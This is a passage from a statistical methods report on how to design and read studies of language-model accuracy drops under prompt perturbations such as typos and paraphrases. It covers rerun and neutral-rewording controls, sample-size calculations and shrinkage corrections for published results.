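In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reach a less reassuring conclusion after applying 15 types of perturbation, including typos, extra spaces and paraphrases, to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Averaged over the perturbations, accuracy without worked examples in the prompt fell by 1.5 points for Claude 4.5 Opus, 4.0 for GPT-5, and 1.1 to 2.8 for six open models. Paraphrases slightly improved most of the open models' scores.

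Romanou and colleagues also calculate a "brittleness score" that doesn't depend on the direction of the change. The score is the share of the total variance in right and wrong answers that comes from differences between versions of the same question, with the rest coming from differences between questions. It was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

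In this report's notation, this score is 1 − ρ, with θ defined over versions. The running example would score 83%, even though its versions are equally hard on average. The score is therefore misleading as a measure of harm on the first view, but it measures the right thing on the second, provided it excludes rerun noise.

Romanou and colleagues leave out rerun noise because they say their evaluation is deterministic. This is reasonable for the open models, where they read off the probabilities of the answer options. But they tested the commercial models by asking for an answer letter through an online service, with Claude at temperature 0 and GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning. Neither setting guarantees the same answer on every run.

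Greedy reruns by Faghih and colleagues disagreed in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases. At Claude's accuracy of 79%, disagreement at those rates would account for about 1 to 15% of the total variance, compared with the 25% or more that Romanou and colleagues attribute to perturbations. Those rates come from other models, so Claude's could be different. Rerunning the unperturbed questions would have measured it.

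*Brittlebench* also reports that a single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Three of them had average scores between 46.9% and 48.7%, and small chance differences are often enough to reorder models that close together. The 63% needs to be compared with how often equally hard versions of the questions would change the ranking.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the same sensitivity to wording could produce both results. If ρ is 0.5, the brittleness score is 50% whatever the accuracy. A model with this score would answer 86% of questions correctly in all 24 configurations if its accuracy were 96%, but only about 15% if its accuracy were 55%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found the most robustness on datasets where models answered almost every question correctly, whereas the open models in *Brittlebench* averaged between 47 and 63%.

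Model size seems to be a poor guide to robustness. In *Brittlebench*, the average drop without worked examples was 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.3 for the 70B version. For Qwen3, it was 1.9 points at 4B, 1.1 at 8B and 2.1 at 32B. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tests changes in vocabulary and sentence structure. It also found that larger models were not consistently more stable and that the pattern depended on the task.

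Two models can have similar accuracy but differ in fragility. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, differed by only one point in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger one gave the same answer in all 24 configurations for 78% of the questions and the smaller one for 56%. Some of that gap could be rerun noise, but the nonsense-text experiment showed a similar contrast after correcting for it. With no extra reasoning, gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.5 scored 81% and 80% on MMLU-Pro, but accuracy on the worst tenth of questions fell by 26 points for gpt-5.4 and 10 for gpt-5.5.

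## How should a perturbation study be designed so that its drop can be believed?

To measure the effect of a perturbation, a researcher needs to know what the same model would have scored on the same items without it. A good design measures that score by rerunning the model on the unperturbed items, instead of assuming that it equals the first baseline score or 100%.

### Choices to make before the first run

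The researcher should perturb every item, including those the model missed at baseline. The data then include items that change from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, which removes the drop that would appear even if the perturbation had no effect. If perturbing every item is impractical, a random sample also avoids this bias, though an estimate from 200 items is less precise than one from 1,000.

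The researcher should also fix the set of perturbations before seeing any answers, which prevents the false drop that comes from reporting only the harmful ones. Romanou and colleagues applied a fixed list of perturbation types and checked whether the changed questions still made sense. A language model judged 100 examples of each type on each benchmark. For the types most likely to damage a question, such as typos and deleted words, three experts also labelled 35 examples each time. Checks like these should include questions the model solved. Reviewers who look only at failures will discard faulty questions only where the model got them wrong, which raises the perturbed score.

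A study should report striking examples separately from averages. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for generating perturbations, reports that typos lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 points over 1,172 science questions, while extra spaces lowered it by 0.3 points. It lists twelve individual flips in a separate table and warns against reading single examples as evidence.

Finally, the researcher should publish both losses and gains so that readers can run McNemar's test. This often takes no extra work. *Fragile Reasoning*, for example, counts only losses as flips, but it tested models on both the original and the altered form of 677 maths problems, so its runs also contain the gains.

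### Repeated runs and the rerun control

Running each condition several times averages out rerun noise. Wang measured how much this helps when comparing models. In one case, Wang used 500 software repair tasks to compare two training methods that started from the same model. With one answer per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero. Averaging over five successive training checkpoints raised that to 3.5. Averaging five results could have raised it to 3.8 at most, so nearly all the noise was of the kind that repetition removes. The proportion could be different in a perturbation study, which compares original and perturbed items rather than pairs of models.

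Lowering the temperature doesn't reduce noise the way extra runs do. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that most of the noise came from the model's sampling at temperature 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Extra runs reduce only the sampling noise, so they can remove less of the total at the lower temperature.

Repeated runs also allow a *rerun control*, in which the researcher runs the unchanged items again and applies the same selection and scoring as in the perturbed run. If the study reports the worst of ten perturbed versions, the control is the worst of ten reruns. If the study covers only solved items, the control reruns those items. A drop in the control can't come from the perturbation, so the researcher compares the perturbed score with the control instead of the first baseline.

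Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, apply this idea to whole answers instead of right-or-wrong scores. Their method tests one prompt at a time:

1. Collect k answers to the original prompt and k to the perturbed one.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how similar each pair of answers is.
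3. Compare the similarities among the original answers with the similarities between original and perturbed answers. The gap between these two distributions is the effect size.
4. Shuffle all 2k answers into two random groups and recalculate the gap. Repeat this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one.

One experiment added an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" before a healthcare question. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles changed the answers significantly, but two of the four other roles did. The medical roles still had effect sizes between 0.20 and 0.25, so this measure can be that far above zero without a detectable change. For a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, an effect size of 0.24 was significant. Because the same effect size can be noise for one model and a real change for another, each model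 needs its own control.

This test detects changes in an answer's meaning rather than its accuracy. It might barely register an answer of 95 instead of 85, but flag a correct answer that comes with a different explanation. Rauba and colleagues also describe their paper as conceptual and call for stronger empirical evidence.

Another of their experiments includes a useful precaution for studies that find no drop. Some changes to a patient's record, such as a new name, should not affect the medical recommendation, while others, such as a different cholesterol level, should. If a study can't detect an effect from the second kind of change, finding no effect from the first kind means little.

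### A neutral rewording as a second control

A rerun uses the same text, so it can't show how much of a drop comes from redraw noise. If greedy decoding were perfectly repeatable, the rerun control would have no losses, and every loss in the perturbed run would look like harm caused by the perturbation.

A study that attributes its drop to a particular kind of change therefore needs a second control, a *neutral rewording* that alters the item about as much but leaves out the suspected cause. For a claim about larger numbers, the control could use new numbers of the same size as the originals. For a claim about a patient's gender, it could be a paraphrase that keeps the gender the same.

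*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested the gender example on 919 medical questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when the patient's gender was changed and in 14.1% when one sentence was paraphrased. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate alone doesn't show gender bias.

The size of the edit matters too, since changing more words will probably change more answers. For their main control, Yang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each prompt while changing the same share of tokens as the edit under test, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts failed, they used the closest paraphrase that changed fewer tokens.

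They then used this control to reanalyse MedPerturb, Gourabathina and colleagues' set of altered patient descriptions. A change of gender or style had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrases in only 5 of 120 tests. Chance alone would produce about six such results at the usual 5% threshold.

Effects can still appear with this control in place. With the same approach, Yang and colleagues found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. They also point out that flip rates don't measure the direction of changes. Two edits could each change 14% of answers, but one might shift them in both directions and the other mostly towards one diagnosis. A study should therefore compare the direction of the changes as well as their number.

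Paraphrasing can also change a question's meaning. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that this occasionally happened despite careful prompts and automated cleaning. If 3% of the control questions in the running example became unanswerable, the control score would fall by about 2.4 points, which would hide most of a real 3.3-point effect.

For perturbations that add text, *Is This Your Final Answer?* gives three requirements that would also suit a control. The added text should stay on topic, neither support nor contradict an answer, and do more than restate the question. Researchers should judge whether a control meets these requirements by reading it. If they keep a control because it didn't lower the score, they have selected it by its results.

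Comparing perturbed questions with neutral rewordings can't settle whether a model has memorised the originals, because both replace the original wording. If a study also tests the originals, the change in score from original to neutral shows whether the original wording affected scores, and the change from neutral to perturbed shows whether the suspected cause lowers them.

### When only solved items can be perturbed

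Selection can be hard to avoid when an expert has to write each perturbation by hand, because a researcher may not want to spend the expert's time on questions the model can't solve. The researcher can then use a *split sample*, with one set of runs to select the questions and a separate set to measure the effect.

In the example from the section on paired tests, the perturbation lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 76.7%, with 150 losses and 117 gains. The table adds a control run on neutral versions of the same items, using the counts we would expect on average.

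| | Perturbed versions | Neutral versions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 800 solved at baseline | 150 | 133 | 17 more |
| Solved, of the 200 missed at baseline | 117 | 133 | 16 fewer |
| Total solved, of 1,000 | 767 | 800 | 33 fewer |

A researcher who perturbs only the 800 solved items and assumes a baseline of 100% will report a drop of 18.8 points. But the model would have missed 133 of those items even without the perturbation. The perturbation accounts for only 17 of the losses, or 2.1 points.

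The standard error of this difference is about 1.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 6 points. Correcting the baseline turned a drop that looked large and certain into a small one that could be due to chance.

The corrected figure applies only to the solved items. The full effect is 33 items, and the other 16 are gains that did not appear among the 200 items the model had missed, so no analysis of the solved items can recover them. In this example, the perturbation lowers accuracy more on the missed items, by 8 points.

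Rerunning the original wording would leave out redraw noise, so the expert would need to write both a neutral and a perturbed version of each item, which doubles the work. Perturbing a random sample may then take less effort.

Split samples also work for choosing the most harmful type of perturbation. For example, the researcher can use half of the items to find the worst of ten types and the other half to measure its effect.

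In their experiment with 10,000 tokens of nonsense text, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026, *The Illusion of Robustness*) used a split sample to measure the loss on the worst tenth of the questions. They split both the baseline answers and those given after the nonsense text, because lucky baseline answers would otherwise have inflated the measured loss. They also swapped the two halves and averaged the results, so that every answer was used.

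For gpt-5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, this method reduced the estimated loss on the worst tenth of questions from 16.9 points to 5.3, so selection had produced more than two thirds of the original figure. The new estimate is unbiased for the questions the method selects, but those may not be exactly the questions the text harms most.

### How many items, and how many runs?

Before starting, the researcher should work out how many items the study needs. With one run per condition, the number depends on the size of the drop, δ, and the share of items that flip, f. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level, the study needs about

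n = 7.85 × (f − δ²)/δ²

items. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a drop of 3.3 points with 26.7% of items flipping, this gives about 1,900 items. The 1,000 items of the running example would detect such a drop only about half the time.

Detecting a small effect takes far more items. At the same flip rate, a study would need about 4,000 items to detect the 2.3-point effect of typos. If only 5% of items flipped, it would need about 730.

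Kotawala warns against the common mistake of multiplying the sample size from a standard calculator by one minus the correlation between the two runs. With several popular tools, this gives half the number needed, because it accounts for the noise in one score instead of two. For scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, a study needs 1,028 items, but the shortcut gives 514. With 514 items, the study would detect the difference only about half the time.

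Repeated runs can reduce the number of items. Miller gives a formula that covers several answers per question. With K runs in each condition, it becomes

n = 7.85 × (ω² + s²/K)/δ².

Here s² is the noise within items, summed across the two conditions, and ω² is the variance of the true effect between items. Extra runs shrink only the s² term.

If the perturbation lowers every item's solve probability by the same amount, ω² is zero, and five runs per item reduce the number of items needed from about 1,900 to about 380. But a perturbation may make some items much harder and others easier. The table compares the two cases, with the average drop held at 3.3 points and the flip rate at 26.7%.

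| Runs per condition | Items needed if the effect is equal | Items needed if effects vary (SD of 20 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,920 | 1,920 |
| 5 | 380 | 610 |
| 20 | 100 | 370 |

When the effect varies between items, the study needs at least 290 items, however many runs it has. Extra runs measure the effect on the chosen items more precisely, but only more items can reduce the uncertainty from sampling them, since another set might have included more of the badly affected ones.

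Repeating runs also doesn't reduce the number of answers needed. If the perturbation has the same effect on every item, five runs on 380 items take as many answers as one run on 1,900. If the effect varies between items, five runs per item take about 60% more answers than one. Running more items is therefore better if items are plentiful, while repeated runs are most useful if items are scarce or expensive to perturb.

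An exception is when the researcher cares only about the particular questions in the test, as in Wang's example of a driving test whose questions are public. The choice of questions then adds no noise, and enough runs will measure the effect to any desired precision.

As in the earlier calculations, each run is assumed to use a fresh version of every item. In one experiment, Jo and Wilson gave each question 20 random rewordings. For smaller budgets, they suggest a two-step procedure that gives more rewordings to the questions with the most variable results.

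A pilot study can estimate how much the effect varies between items, but chance variation between runs inflates the estimate. With five runs per condition, the observed effects in the running example would have a standard deviation of about 23 points even if the true effect were the same for every item. Wang's method subtracts this chance variation. In a test with five answers per maths problem, omitting the correction produced errors of about 70% in the estimated variance, even with 2,000 problems.

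### Correcting published results that lack reruns

Many published studies report only the solved items and include no reruns. Readers can still estimate the missing baseline by *shrinkage*, which means moving an observed score part of the way towards the average. If μ is the model's accuracy on the whole benchmark and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the expected score of the solved items in a fresh run is

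μ + ρ(1 − μ).

This is the null-drop formula in another form. It holds for any distribution of solve probabilities, so readers don't need to assume a Beta distribution. In the running example it gives 83.3%. The model solved 81.2% of the same items after perturbation, so the corrected drop is again 2.1 points.

Researchers rarely publish ρ, but Wang's results offer a possible default. Across many benchmarks, the solve probabilities of questions roughly followed a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the average accuracy. For any such distribution, ρ is 0.5, so the null drop is half of 1 − μ. The table shows how much the choice of ρ matters in the running example if the reader doesn't know the true value.

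| Assumed ρ | Estimated fresh baseline | Corrected drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (true value in the example) | 83.3% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 (Wang's curve) | 90.0% | 8.8 |
| 0.59 (lowest value on the code benchmark) | 91.8% | 10.6 |
| 0.95 (highest value on the code benchmark) | 99.0% | 17.8 |

A borrowed ρ can therefore leave most of the false drop uncorrected. Wang's default describes repeated answers to the same wording, so it leaves out redraw noise, and including that noise would lower ρ. It also pools answers from several models with similar accuracy, which hides some of the differences between items for any one model, so a single model's ρ could be higher. It fits poorly when a model is close to guessing on a multiple-choice test. Readers should try a range of ρ values and check whether the conclusion holds.

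Shrinkage also assumes that the solved items came from the whole benchmark and that μ is the right average for them. If the benchmark mixes easy arithmetic with hard geometry, each subject should have its own μ and ρ. Even then, the method corrects only the average and can't show which of the 150 losses the perturbation caused.

### A checklist for reading a reported drop

- Did the researchers perturb every item, or a random sample? If they kept only the items the model had solved, selection alone could produce a drop of up to 1 − μ.
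- Did they choose the perturbations before seeing the model's answers? If they searched for harmful ones, look for a second measurement on new items or new versions.
- Did the model get the same number of attempts in both conditions? A worst-of-ten score needs a worst-of-ten baseline.
- Does the baseline come from runs that played no part in the selection?
- Did they publish both losses and gains?
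- How large is the drop in a rerun control? If the claim is about one kind of change, how large is it for a neutral rewording?
- Does the confidence interval allow for related questions, and does the significance test allow for every perturbation the researchers tried?
- Did anyone check that the perturbed questions still have the right reference answers and are no harder than the originals?
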